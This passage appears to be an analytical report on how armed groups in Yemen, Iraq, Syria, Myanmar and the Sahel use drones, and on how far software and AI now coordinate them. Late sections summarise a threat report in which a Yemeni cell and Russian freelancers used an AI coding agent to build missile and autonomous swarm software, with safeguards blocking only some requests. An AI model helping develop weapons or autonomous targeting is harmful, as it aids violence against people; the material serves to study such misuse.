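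Iraqi militias are the hardest to assess. Besides the drone that killed three Americans at Tower 22, one from Iraq killed two Israeli soldiers in the Golan Heights in October 2024. The militias have claimed many other attacks, most of them unconfirmed. In 2024 they and the Houthis began to announce joint operations against Israel. The UN panel treats one of these, on 19 December 2024, as a coordinated attack, but the evidence of coordination it reproduces is a Houthi statement. The two groups may also have acted together on 27 July 2026, when Saudi Arabia said an Iran-backed militia in Iraq had attacked its energy sites. CSIS thinks the Houthis were perhaps involved. Two groups on opposite sides of Saudi Arabia could certainly stretch its defences, but they could also have attacked in the same week without coordinating, because both were angry about the same war.

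### What would settle the disagreement

In these cases, combining weapons helped most when people also took part in the attack. Boat crews could return to an abandoned ship, and fighters could go through a broken fence. There is little sign that mixing drones with missiles improved the Houthis' results against warships. Iran's help looks more important for range and hitting power, because ballistic missiles were the weapons that hit ships most often in early 2024 and that reached Israel's main airport. The evidence so far therefore supports the sceptics, though mostly on long-range attacks. The Houthis and Hamas seem to have learned to coordinate boats and ground fighters themselves, after years of outside support.

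The UN list has too few attacks for much confidence in the difference between combined attacks, which hit 67% of ships, and single ones, which hit 43%. It includes six combined attacks and 14 single ones. If those were the true hit rates, a study would need nearly 70 attacks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

A better test would count every launch, including weapons that failed on the way, and record each weapon's type, when it arrived, and whether it hit, missed or was intercepted. It would also record how many warships or interceptors were within reach. Navies have much of this data in their radar records but publish mainly their successes. Houthi figures are no more helpful. The group's leader claimed more than 1,679 attacks by July 2025, three times ACLED's count to June, and may have been counting weapons rather than attacks.

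Determining how much the sponsor contributed would also require dates. If hits rose within months of a known Iranian delivery or training course and fell after a long interruption in that support, while the group kept combining its weapons in the same way, that would suggest the sponsor's help made the difference. If hits rose when the group changed only the timing of its attacks, using the same weapons against the same escorts, that would suggest coordination was the cause.

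## What groups without a state arsenal achieved

Iran gave its allies ballistic missiles and long-range drones. Most armed groups have no such supplier and rely on weapons they can buy in shops, build in workshops or capture. The sceptics expect few of these groups to coordinate their weapons on a large scale without years of practice.

### Iraq, Syria and Myanmar

Islamic State was the first group without a state arsenal to run a large drone programme. It bought quadcopters and parts through front companies abroad, adapted them in its own workshops and announced a drone unit in January 2017, during the battle for Mosul. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, later described a 24-hour period in which 70 drones appeared, with as many as 12 overhead at once, and nearly halted the Iraqi advance. Iraqi forces still retook the city that July. Islamic State had shown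 that a group without a state sponsor could fly a dozen drones over one battlefield at once, though it had oil money, taxes and a large city to work in.

On the night of 5 January 2018, 13 home-made winged drones flew at two Russian bases in Syria, ten of them at the Khmeimim air base. Russia said that it shot down seven, took control of the other six electronically and suffered no damage. It also hinted that a state had helped the attackers, whose identity remains uncertain. Even by the Russian defence ministry's account, a few mortars had done more harm at Khmeimim less than a week earlier, when their shells killed two Russian servicemen. The newspaper Kommersant reported that the shells also destroyed at least seven aircraft, which the ministry denied.

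Myanmar is now the most active drone theatre after Ukraine, according to Horsey and colleagues. In October 2023 three ethnic armies began an offensive in the north, bombing army outposts with drones before attacking them with infantry. By early January more than 2,000 soldiers had surrendered in the town of Laukkai. The three armies had thousands of fighters and long experience, so their success wasn't due to drones alone. Drones achieved much less on their own. In April 2024 the resistance said it had flown 29 drones at military sites in the capital, Naypyidaw, and the army reported no casualties.

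Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that governed Idlib in north-western Syria, used FPV drones and larger one-way attack drones in the offensive it began on 27 November 2024. The group took Aleppo within days and Damascus on 8 December. The Washington Post reported that Ukrainian intelligence had sent the group about 20 drone operators and 150 FPV drones a few weeks before the offensive, but the newspaper's Western sources thought this help played only a modest part. The Syrian army was already weak, and its main allies, Russia and Hezbollah, were busy with other wars.

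Drones seem to have helped most when fighters advanced with them, and least in the attacks on Khmeimim and Naypyidaw, which used drones alone. Those two targets were also much better guarded than a rural outpost, which may explain part of the difference.

### 245 incidents in the Sahel

The evidence is more detailed for the Sahel, the dry belt along the southern edge of the Sahara. Four groups use armed drones in and around it. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate, is the most active. The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg-led separatist group in northern Mali, uses the most advanced methods. The other two are Islamic State's West Africa Province (ISWAP), which operates mostly in Nigeria, and its Sahel Province (ISSP), which operates mainly in Mali and Niger.

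Lyammouri and Milnes recorded 245 incidents up to July 2026, 69% of them against fixed sites such as bases and militia camps. Most attacks involved one to three drones. In 23 attacks, drones supported a ground assault, and in ten of those the drones and fighters struck at the same time from different directions.

Defenders used counter-drone equipment in only ten cases, so a single drone was usually about as likely to arrive as each drone in a large group. Drones reached even the four military sites where governments and their partners had invested most, and no counter-drone system seems to have engaged them there.

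Some of the study's counts are inconsistent. Lyammouri and Milnes list ten engagements by counter-drone equipment, but elsewhere they describe the one at Gao as the only documented case in which an active system was credited with engaging drones. They also give the number of milestones in the groups' development as 12 in one place and 13 in another.

*African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*, a Reuters investigation (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), reports that ACLED counted 187 drone attacks by JNIM between 2023 and mid-November 2026, along with 48 by the FLA and its predecessors and 15 by ISWAP. The total of 250 is only five more than Lyammouri and Milnes found, although ACLED's count runs more than four months longer. The two counts probably use different rules about what to include. Both show a large number of small attacks, most of them by one group.

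### Why JNIM kept to its simplest method

In JNIM's first drone attack, in September 2023, a quadcopter dropped two bombs on a rival militia in central Mali, but neither exploded. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the group had prepared for about three months. According to ACLED, JNIM's reported drone attacks rose from that one in 2023 to more than 80 in 2025.

Many of the later attacks achieved little more. GNET, a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, describes six from March 2025, most of which were bomb drops on military bases. Those in Burkina Faso caused no damage or casualties, but one in the Ségou area of Mali killed a militia member and seriously injured about a dozen other people.

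JNIM can do more than this. It flew its first one-way attack drone into a Togolese outpost in April 2025. Two months later it carried out a combined cross-border assault, which Lyammouri and Milnes think took about 14 months to prepare. They write that JNIM has shown no new ability since then and has relied increasingly on dropping bombs, because a drone that drops a bomb can return and fly again.

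A group can save many drones by reusing them. Suppose it has 20 drones, each with an 80% chance of surviving any one flight. Each drone makes five flights on average before the group loses it, so the group gets about 100 attacks. If it flew the drones into their targets, it would get 20 attacks, and each would have to do five times as much damage to achieve the same total, which is unlikely against a militia camp with no defences.

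JNIM's choice is therefore weak evidence that it lacks skill. As in Gilli and Gilli's dispute with Horowitz, the group may not need a better method, since it can pressure governments in other ways, such as by blockading towns.

JNIM may be changing course. Analysts told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that it flew more one-way attack drones in 2026. *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (Noude, 2026) reports that on 28 September JNIM drones struck a convoy of Malian soldiers and Russian paramilitaries near Niono, and fighters on the ground then attacked it, killing at least four Russians. JNIM had used both methods before, so this doesn't contradict Lyammouri and Milnes. But it suggests that the group had more drones to spare, or had found targets worth losing them for.

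### Twenty-five drones at Gao

In the region's largest drone attack, on 11 March 2026, the FLA sent about 25 drones in two waves at Camp Firhoun Ag Alinsar, a base at Gao airport in northern Mali. Russia's Africa Corps, a paramilitary force under the Russian defence ministry, had an air-defence system there, which reportedly shot down about 12 of the drones. Satellite images from the next day showed no major damage, and the Malian army reported none.

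The 12 drones that the system intercepted, out of 25, were probably all in the first wave. Lyammouri and Milnes write that it intercepted 12 of the 25 drones "from the first wave", which read literally would put all 25 in that wave, but they also say that the system stopped most of the first wave and failed against the next.

On that reading, 13 of the 25 drones (52%) got past the air defences, close to the 55% in the earlier worked example of saturation. But the 52% counts arrivals rather than damage. Some of the 13 may have missed or failed to explode, and those that worked carried small charges into a large camp. The second wave's munitions were a type that injures people more than it damages buildings, so much of their effect might not have been visible in satellite images.

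The FLA seems to have put a great deal of effort into this modest result:

| What the attack took | Figure | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Drones flown | About 25 | Reports at the time |
| Pilots | 18 | A journalist's report |
| Supporting team | About 54 people | Estimate from Ukrainian data |
| Training | About 8,600 hours | Estimate from Ukrainian data |
| Drones lost in training | About 180 | Estimate from Ukrainian data |

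If the estimates are right, each pilot trained for nearly 480 hours, or about 60 eight-hour days. The FLA used up 180 drones in practice, about seven for each of the 25 it flew at Gao. At $400 each, the attack drones would have cost $10,000 and the practice drones $72,000, together the price of two or three Shaheds, so money was probably not the main obstacle. Finding, training and organising dozens of people was harder, as one would expect from adoption-capacity theory when a weapon is cheap.

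However, nobody has observed the FLA training on this scale. Lyammouri and Milnes adjusted reports from Ukrainian schools and soldiers for ten local conditions, including heat, dust and the difficulty of getting supplies. They concluded that the FLA may have begun preparing in July 2024, some 20 months before the attack. A group content with worse pilots could have spent much less time. Since the attack did little visible damage, a shorter course would fit the result equally well.

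The Gao attack also doesn't provide the best evidence for the coordination view, which would be a group flying many more drones than it had pilots. The FLA had 18 pilots, and if the two waves were about the same size, each had 12 or 13 drones, so the group could have flown both waves with one pilot per drone and an agreed timetable.

On 23 March the Malian army raided a site about 20 kilometres from the city and said it found around 20 launch pads but only two armed drones, according to WAVN's *Malian Army Destroys Explosive Drones in Gao Operation* (2026). If the site belonged to the FLA, the group seems to have had more launch pads than drones. A month later, according to Long War Journal (2026), the FLA and JNIM attacked Gao together but took only part of it, while Malian and Russian troops held out in former UN positions. The 25 drones evidently hadn't weakened the garrison enough to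 make it collapse.

### Fewer drones at Niamey and Kidal

Two other attacks that year used fewer drones, as far as anyone knows, and achieved much more. On the night of 28 January, ISSP fighters rode motorcycles into Niamey, Niger's capital, and attacked the country's main military airfield and the civilian airport beside it. They damaged at least three hangars and two passenger aircraft, burned at least one helicopter and set fire to an ammunition depot.

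The drones' role in the Niamey airport attack is uncertain. In the ACLED comment *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack is the first-ever*, Serwat (2026) notes that some reports describe drones delivering explosives while others mention only mortars and rocket-propelled grenades. Al Jazeera's *Are 'low-cost, high-impact' drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* (2026) attributes the breach of the hangars to those older weapons. In an interview with CTC Sentinel (2026), the journalist Wassim Nasr describes a night attack that ISSP monitored with drones. He says fighters outside the base fired in support without hitting their own side, a skill he considers more important than any weapon.

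The second attack was on Kidal, a northern city that the Malian army and Russian mercenaries had retaken from the separatists in 2023. The FLA and JNIM attacked it on 25 April 2026 as part of a nationwide offensive and quickly overran it. The FLA's footage from Kidal shows only four drone strikes. According to Janes, the withdrawing forces left behind ground-control equipment for Turkish-made military drones.

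Drones may have helped more in the weeks before Kidal fell. The FLA said it struck Malian and Russian forces seven times in March, according to *Malian Insurgents Attack With Drones* (2026) in ADF, a US Africa Command magazine. ADF's *Africa Corps Adds Drones in Mali* (2026) connects the loss of Kidal to earlier drone attacks on two smaller bases, Anéfis and Aguelhok.

Nasr's explanation seems more convincing. JNIM and the FLA had allied in early 2025, and by attacking many places at once they forced Russia's Africa Corps to choose what to protect. Africa Corps, which has only about 2,500 men in Mali, concentrated on the capital, Bamako, and then negotiated a safe withdrawal from Kidal. Nasr calls the weapons "nothing groundbreaking" and credits the groups' improved command and control. A suicide car bombing that killed the defence minister had perhaps the greatest political effect of any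 attack that weekend.

People coordinated these attacks on a large scale. Africa Corps said that 10,000 to 12,000 militants took part nationwide, though a high figure would help it explain its retreat. Mali's government announced one death and 16 injuries from that day's attacks (Africanews, 2026), a toll that is hard to believe for an offensive that took a city. Even if Africa Corps exaggerated tenfold, at least 1,000 fighters took part, and four filmed drone strikes would be a small share of the effort.

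Niamey also provides the first case for comparison, a similar assault apparently carried out without drones. In June, JNIM fighters arrived by taxi and attacked the same airport, and Nigerien forces repelled them after more than two hours of gunfire, according to SOFX's *JNIM Assault on Niamey Airport Follows Islamic State Strike at Same Site* (2026).

| Attack in 2026 | Drones | Fighters on the ground | Result |
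|---|---|---|---|
| Niamey, January | Number and role unclear | Yes | Damaged hangars and aircraft, burned a depot |
| Gao, March | About 25 | None reported | No major visible damage |
| Kidal, April | Four strikes on film | Yes, from two groups | Captured the city |
| Niamey, June | None reported | Yes | Failed |

Four attacks can't establish that fighters and drones need each other. Niger had good reason to guard the airport better after January, and a different group carried out the second assault. JNIM had also closed Bamako's airport for roughly three days in September 2024 with what Nasr calls a "classical" raid, in which fighters went in and died there.

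The governments have also responded. Lewis (2026) reports in *Russia's Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase* that air and drone strikes by Africa Corps and the Malian army have more than doubled since April, and that recorded deaths from them have risen by nearly 150%. Africa Corps now flies its own one-way attack drones there. The rebels have made flying more dangerous for their opponents, but Corey-Boulet and colleagues' claim that cheap drones have deprived governments of their air superiority seems too strong for Mali.

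### Help from Ukraine

The FLA may have had a state sponsor. In August 2024 Le Monde reported that Ukrainian special services had offered Tuareg rebels information and drone training, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian special services train Mali rebels to operate drones, media reports*. The FLA's spokesman, Mohamed Elmaouloud Ramadane, has since told Reuters that Ukrainians trained the separatists on a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023. The separatists first used one-way attack drones about ten months later, in the battle of Tinzaouaten. Ramadane denies that Ukraine provided drones, weapons or other equipment, as eNCA's *From Donbas to the desert* reports.

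The help may have grown since then. In April 2026, Goxho described Ukrainian specialists as training FLA fighters. In September, *Ukraine is fighting Russia anywhere it can*, a CNN report (Kottasová, 2026), described about 15 Ukrainian specialists in northern Mali who trained fighters and helped run operations. One said he coordinated the rebels' operations remotely and that Ukrainians had helped take Kidal.

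Ukraine's foreign ministry rejects the accusation that it supports illegal armed groups. allAfrica's *Ukraine Allegedly Supporting Mali Militia* (2026) reports that the German broadcaster DW had not verified CNN's account. The specialists also have a reason to exaggerate their part in a victory over Russia. But the FLA acknowledges the training, and a proud separatist movement would be unlikely to invent it.

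If Ukraine's government arranged even just the training, it was a state sponsor in the sense used here. Lyammouri and Milnes write that none of the Sahel's armed groups has a state sponsor, but they mean a government that could supply drones on an industrial scale. A month's course and 15 advisers cost far less than what Iran gave the Houthis, and a government can more easily deny having provided them.

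In *Who Wins From Ukraine's Drones in Mali?* (allAfrica, 2026), the analyst Sergey Eledinov argues that 15 specialists cannot raise the general level of the fighters or change the character of the war, and that the FLA and JNIM took Kidal themselves. This is plausible for Kidal, which fell mainly to ground forces. It is less persuasive for Gao, where the FLA mainly needed 18 competent pilots and 15 instructors could have made a large difference.

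The other groups have had less known outside help. Rassler, quoted in ADF's *Drone Terror Rising* (2026), calls African extremists' drone work "mostly homegrown", since they can learn from videos of the war in Ukraine. But UN experts reported in 2025 that Islamic State had sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to share drone skills with its branches in the region. The results so far look limited. According to Lawfare, ISWAP's first armed drone attacks, in December 2024, used four drones. Its total of 15 attacks is less than a tenth of JNIM's.

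Know-how can also pass between groups. Nasr reports that the 2025 alliance included an exchange of capabilities, and that the FLA has used roadside bombs from JNIM because it has no bomb-makers of its own. Corey-Boulet and colleagues could not establish whether JNIM benefited from the FLA's drone training in return. Lyammouri and Milnes find that new methods in the region have sometimes passed from one group to another in as little as two months. Ukraine's training may therefore have reached groups it did not intend to train.

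### Stock or skill

Lyammouri and Milnes conclude that a shortage of drones, not skill, probably prevents these groups from doing more damage. Together, the groups have demonstrated every advanced method in the study, but they rarely use any of them. Ukraine made an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024. At that rate, making the 205 drones supposedly used in the Gao attack and its training took about 50 minutes. To approach that volume, the groups would need their own industry or a state to supply them.

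Several facts support this. JNIM prefers the method that saves drones, the FLA flew few of them at Kidal, and the army found almost none at the site near Gao. Pilots have also improved quickly. Among the attacks in which Lyammouri and Milnes could assess the pilot, the share showing only basic skill fell from about 71% in 2024 to 43% a year later, while the share showing advanced skill rose from 3% to 16%.

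But a group that has carried out an attack once hasn't shown that it could do so every week. The Gao attack proves that the FLA had 18 pilots for one day, but it isn't evidence about JNIM. Lyammouri and Milnes attribute the small number of strikes at Kidal to unreliable equipment and a shortage of both operators and drones. The comparison with Ukraine sets the standard too high, because Ukraine needs millions of drones to face a large army with extensive defences along a very long front, while most bases in the Sahel have no counter-drone equipment.

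A more basic difficulty is that a group's stock of drones and its pilots' skill depend on each other. An estimated 180 of the 205 drones, or 88%, were lost in training. A group with few drones can't train many pilots, and pilots who need a lot of practice soon use up the drones. Software that makes drones easier to fly could therefore also ease a shortage of them. If better controls had halved the training losses, the FLA would have saved 90 drones, enough for more than three further attacks the size of Gao.

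Here too, the limit may be organisational capacity rather than the stock of drones. Groups that collect taxes and run smuggling networks, as ACLED says the region's jihadists do, can afford drones that cost a few hundred dollars. Experts told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that the groups buy commercial models, smuggle them into the desert and refit them there. If so, the limit is probably how many drones a network can move and convert without losing them to customs officers or raids. That fits the sceptics' argument better than a lack of equipment would.

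### What the Sahel leaves open

Groups without a state arsenal can coordinate simple weapons, but so far they have done it with many people and long preparation, as the sceptics said. The sceptics overstated the need for sponsors, because Islamic State managed without one at Mosul and the FLA seems to have needed instructors more than weapons. Massed launches at Khmeimim, Naypyidaw and Gao used about 67 drones in total and caused no confirmed major damage. Drones have been more useful to forces that could also send fighters.

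A sudden change in supply would help show whether a group lacks drones or skilled pilots. If a group captured or received several hundred drones and began flying advanced attacks within weeks, it had lacked drones. An improvement that took many months would mean it had lacked skilled pilots. Customs seizures and army raids would show the effect of losing drones, if someone matched their dates to the record of attacks.

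Ukraine's role is harder to separate out while its specialists are still there. If they left and the FLA still flew as well as before, that would show the training had given it a lasting ability. An attack on the scale of Gao by JNIM alone, without foreign instructors, would be stronger evidence that the knowledge now spreads without a sponsor's help.

How much drones add to a ground assault should be the easiest of these questions to answer. Groups in the Sahel frequently attack bases, usually without drones, and ACLED already records many of those raids. A study could match raids without drones to the 23 combined assaults by number of attackers, garrison size and whether the defenders had warning, and compare how often the base fell.

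## How much of the coordination has been handed to software

The rebels at Gao used 18 pilots to fly about 25 drones, so people rather than software probably did the coordinating. A weaker group could attempt the same with two or three people only if software did most of that work. States have handed some of the coordination to software, but how much differs between navigation, the final approach, control of several vehicles and planning, the four jobs that cheap autonomy can take over.

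### Navigation and the final approach

Armed groups handed navigation over to software years ago. The Houthis, for example, have fired many Shahed-type drones at ships and at Israel. These drones cost tens of thousands of dollars each, which a group with a sponsor or a tax base can afford. Each drone flies a preset route, but a planner still has to time the launches if several are to arrive together.

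States now use software for the final approach too. On current Ukrainian FPV drones, the pilot picks the target and software flies the last few hundred metres, according to Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). Russia may have gone further and let software pick the target. On 6 July 2026, a small winged drone apparently heading for a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who studied the wreckage of this and other drones believe that AI chose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites The New York Times.

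A test in Sweden in January 2026 is better documented because the developers wanted to publicise it. A small drone flew over a test range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. A pilot stood by but did not intervene, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026). The press called the drone "NATO-backed", which seems to refer to Scaleout, the company that developed the software. NATO's start-up accelerator selected Scaleout in 2025, according to Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*.

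People did more of the work in this test than the headlines imply. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that people set the mission and its limits, and that the drone relied on a map drawn by a person. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* describes the software as selecting targets "based on mission requirements", so somebody had decided beforehand which targets counted as valuable. Choosing a target without a pilot isn't entirely new. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radars by itself, though a radar is easier to pick out than a vehicle because it transmits a signal. The Swedish test also used only one drone, so it involved no coordination.

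No armed group in the attacks described so far is known to have let software choose its targets. It is harder to rule out that software flew the final approach, because a video of a strike looks much the same whether a pilot or a program is flying.

### One operator, several drones

Controlling several vehicles is the task that matters most to the view that coordination makes cheap weapons effective. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (November 2026) described a system already in use at the front. An operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes for a group of drones and keeps them from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area by themselves. The operator can switch between them with a click and takes manual control only in the final minutes.

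The Da Vinci Wolves, an assault battalion, was one of the first units to use the system regularly, and uses it to deliver cargo. The battalion's deliveries doubled within a month, though the ministry gives no totals. The ministry credits the software, but the battalion may have received more drones or had better weather that month.

Software of this kind reduces the number of pilots needed, but an operator must still finish each flight manually, which also limits what the system could do in an attack. If the operator needs three minutes for each of five drones, the last drone will arrive 12 minutes after the first. That delay hardly matters when delivering food and ammunition, but saturating defenses requires the drones to arrive together.

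Swarmer, a company whose programs Ukrainian units use, sells software that lets drones adjust to one another in flight. A person chooses the target and orders the strike, and the software then works out which drone attacks first and when, according to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. This meets the strict definition of a swarm, although the swarms are small.

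In two other examples, one operator handles several drones. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit, assigns five bomber drones to one person because it is short of people. In Florida in January 2026, the software company Auterion (2026) had one operator direct three armed drones at three separate targets.

| Who | Drones used together | People controlling them | Stage |
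|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer, typical mission | 3 | 3 | Combat |
| Lasar's Group | 5 | 1 | Combat unit |
| Auterion | 3 | 1 | Live-fire test |
| Swarmer, largest reported success | 25 | Not reported | Test |

These numbers are far below RUSI's current figure of 100 vehicles per operator, which probably reflects demonstrations rather than what soldiers do. Swarmer designed its software for up to 690 drones but was still preparing a test with 100 when The Wall Street Journal reported on it.

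The first row is the most surprising. A typical Swarmer mission uses one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, with a crew of an operator, a planner and a navigator. That is one person per drone, slightly more than the FLA needed at Gao, where it is not known to have used software of this kind. The software's main benefit may be that the drones can keep working together when the crew can seldom contact them. That would matter more to an army facing heavy jamming than to a rebel group attacking an outpost with no electronic defences.

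People also kept the decision to use force. In Florida the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe the same division of labour in Ukraine, where the operator confirms each target. They add that good intelligence has to come first, because a drone fails if it is sent to the wrong place, however well it navigates. Even with software to control the drones, someone still has to gather and check that intelligence.

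### How widely Ukraine uses this software

Fink and Westlake write that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. They say they develop such systems, so they have an interest in reporting a large number. Still, the figure seems to contradict RUSI's claim that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine.

The two claims are easier to reconcile given the size of the war. Over 30 months, 100,000 missions is about 3,300 a month. If each used three drones, that would be about 10,000 flights a month, while Ukraine made roughly 180,000 drones a month in 2024. A "supported" mission may not even have involved several drones. So small swarms have probably become routine for some units, but they remain a small part of how Ukraine fights.

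Swarmer's accounts also suggest limited adoption. The company had revenue of $310,000 in 2025 and lost $8.5 million, according to razomua.media's *Swarmer heads to Nasdaq*. AI CERTs gives the only available price, a licence fee of $250 to $6,000 per unit. If that price is right, and licences were the company's only income, it sold about 50 to 1,240 licences that year. Some Ukrainian military units may have received the software free.

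At those prices, software for 25 drones would cost between $6,250 and $150,000. The practice drones that the FLA supposedly lost before Gao would have cost about $72,000, so software that halved the losses would save about $36,000, enough to cover the lowest price but not the highest. A rebel group can't simply order a licence, so it would have to get the software from a sponsor, steal it or write its own.

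Norway's experience suggests that writing and proving such software takes years. The country's defence research institute, FFI, first flew its swarm in 2020, and soldiers tested it during a winter exercise in 2024, according to FFI's *The Army has received its first swarm drones*. Norway is rich and was not at war, so a group under more pressure might accept less reliable software and get it sooner.

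### Planning

States have handed over much less of the planning. In a closed military test in California, the start-up Scout AI gave a command to a large AI model, which planned a mission and passed parts of it to smaller models on an off-road vehicle and several drones. The system found a target and destroyed it with an explosive drone, according to TechSpot. This is orchestration as this report defines it, except that the large model was directing weapons rather than using a booking site and a spreadsheet.

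But the model planned only one short mission, after people had supplied the vehicles, the explosives and the goal. Planning a campaign also means deciding which targets are worth attacking, finding a place to prepare, and working out what to do after a failure. The Security Service of Ukraine spent 18 months on these tasks for Spiderweb. None of the armed groups described so far is known to have given these tasks to software.

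### What the lack of known swarms proves

No non-state group is known to have used a true swarm in any of the attacks described so far. The Houthis' drones followed planned routes, and the FLA had almost one pilot per drone.

How much this absence proves depends on whether anyone would have noticed. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators in Ukraine found object-recognition code, unencrypted and still readable, in the wreckage of a Russian drone. But Ukraine has many specialists and a strong reason to examine every fragment. An army in the Sahel that loses an outpost may never recover the drones, and soldiers under attack can't tell whether the drones are exchanging data. Databases of attacks mostly record how many drones there were and whom they hit.

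Suppose that each true swarm attack had a 5% chance of leaving evidence that someone recovered, understood and published. If groups had carried out five such attacks, there would be a 77% chance that none was publicly known. If they had carried out 100, the chance would fall below 1%. The 5% is a guess, but the absence of evidence is probably a good reason to think that armed groups don't use swarms regularly, though it does little to show that none has ever tried.

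Current drone use also gives reason to doubt that many have tried. States with large drone industries still mostly use three to five drones at a time, and most groups in the Sahel send one to three drones against bases that can't shoot them down, so they would gain little from a swarm.

### A weapons team in Yemen

Software can also help a weak actor by doing the work of the engineers who design a weapon. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's September 2026 threat report on misuse of its Claude models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and includes six cases connected with conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

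In the Yemeni case, a cell in the north of the country was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. The cell used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of human software engineers. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once and gave each a role, such as writing code, reviewing it or doing research, much as the head of a small engineering team would.

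Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the cell's requests. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed, since members asked Claude within hours to help them find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon. It banned the members' accounts, but they had already built simulation tools that run without Claude.

Anthropic doesn't say who the cell worked for. The Houthis control most of northern Yemen, and a group that test-fires rockets there probably has at least their permission. The Houthis already have missiles that can reach Israel, most likely thanks to Iran. If the cell did work for them, its purpose may have been to depend less on Iranian engineers. AI would then be a partial substitute for a state sponsor, which matters more than saving on salaries. But a cell working for the Houthis would also have had access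 to the workshops, launch sites and experience of a movement that governs millions of people.

The report assesses the uplift as fairly modest. In the four weapons development cases, including this one, the users had Claude build and refine software for hardware they already had and understood. Claude did skilled work for capable people, so the cell isn't evidence that a beginner could develop a missile. Anthropic also says it could see only a limited part of the programme. A successful test that nobody discussed with Claude might not have appeared in Anthropic's records.

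### Freelancers in Russia

The other case bears more directly on coordination. A small group of Russians, probably freelancers, set out to build a swarm of FPV attack drones that could operate without a pilot. They designed it so that software could choose targets, including people, and order an explosion without anyone's approval. Claude Code wrote and tested much of the software.

The group started in mid-May 2026 and within four months had software running in simulation and on real electronic boards. Anthropic doesn't report a flight or an attack, so the swarm hadn't reached the stage Norway's had reached in 2020, though the Norwegian institute had far more people and money.

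Anthropic judges that this was a specialised team rather than part of the Russian state. Eight of the nine accounts it linked to the group were used only for ordinary freelance work. However, the members had ties to a regional university and claimed to have received money from Russian state bodies, including the defence ministry. Anthropic could not verify those claims. If they are true, the group had a sponsor. Either way, it had technical training that most armed groups lack.

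This seems to be the nearest thing on record to a non-state swarm. It supports the optimists about coordination, because a few freelancers could attempt something that would recently have required a company. But the sceptics can point out that the freelancers were engineers, that their work was still in development, and that they had no known supply of armed drones.

Anthropic notes that governments, UN panels and outside investigators have usually uncovered weapons programmes of this kind by examining recovered hardware. A company that runs an AI model can find one before there is any hardware to recover, but only among its own customers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, leave no record with a company.

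### Testing the models on simulated drones

Anthropic published a companion study on the same day as the threat report to measure how good models are at this kind of work. Each model received a written task and wrote software to control a simulated small drone. The model could test the software and revise it based on the results, usually over 12 flights. One task was to fly the drone into a vehicle, and another was to drop a payload within five metres of a target.

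The table gives success rates in per cent. Kimi K3 is an open-weight Chinese model, and the others are Anthropic's.

| Task | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a vehicle, easiest setting | 80 | 70 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Hit a vehicle, average of nine settings | 20 | 13 | 10 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Drop a payload, easiest setting | Nearly 100 | 92 | Nearly 100 | 92 | 83 |
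| Drop a payload, hardest setting | 28 | 4 | 7 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The best models did well on the easy versions and poorly on the hard ones. No model succeeded in some of the settings for hitting a vehicle, or in the hardest setting of a third task, in which the drone had to navigate with an unreliable satellite signal. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, was far behind the best models at hitting a vehicle but nearly level with them on the easiest payload drop, so how far open-weight models trail depends a lot on the task.

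Anthropic considers these results a lower bound because the models had no internet access and no human partner, and a motivated person could fix some of their mistakes. That is plausible, but simulation also leaves out problems such as faulty motors, and Anthropic accepts that nothing replaces testing real hardware.

The study doesn't measure uplift, which would require Anthropic to give the same task to people with and without a model and compare the results. A model that succeeds 80% of the time adds little for an engineer who would succeed anyway, but it could greatly help someone who would otherwise fail. The drone tasks also involved only one drone at a time, so they don't directly test whether a model could write the software for a swarm, which is the most important question for the coordination view.

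### Cheaper software and the rest of the work

In both of Anthropic's cases, AI seems to have made the software easier to produce while leaving the rest of the work about as hard as before. The Yemeni cell still had to build a rocket, find somewhere to fire it and accept the loss when it failed. Anthropic expects materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now.

How much cheaper software helps depends on how much of a project is software. If software is a share s of the total work, and AI makes that part k times faster, the work that remains is

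(1 − s) + s ÷ k

Suppose software is 30% of the work on a missile and AI makes that part ten times faster. The total work falls by 27%, and even eliminating the software work would cut it by only 30%. For a swarm of shop-bought drones, software might be 80% of the work, because someone else has already built the aircraft. The same speedup would then cut the total by 72%.

These shares are invented, but the difference between the two projects is probably real. AI engineering should help weak actors more with swarms than with missiles, so the Russian case may matter more than the Yemeni one, even though the Yemenis got as far as a launch. However, the calculation covers only development, not the drones and explosives that every attack would use up.

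### Counting the crew

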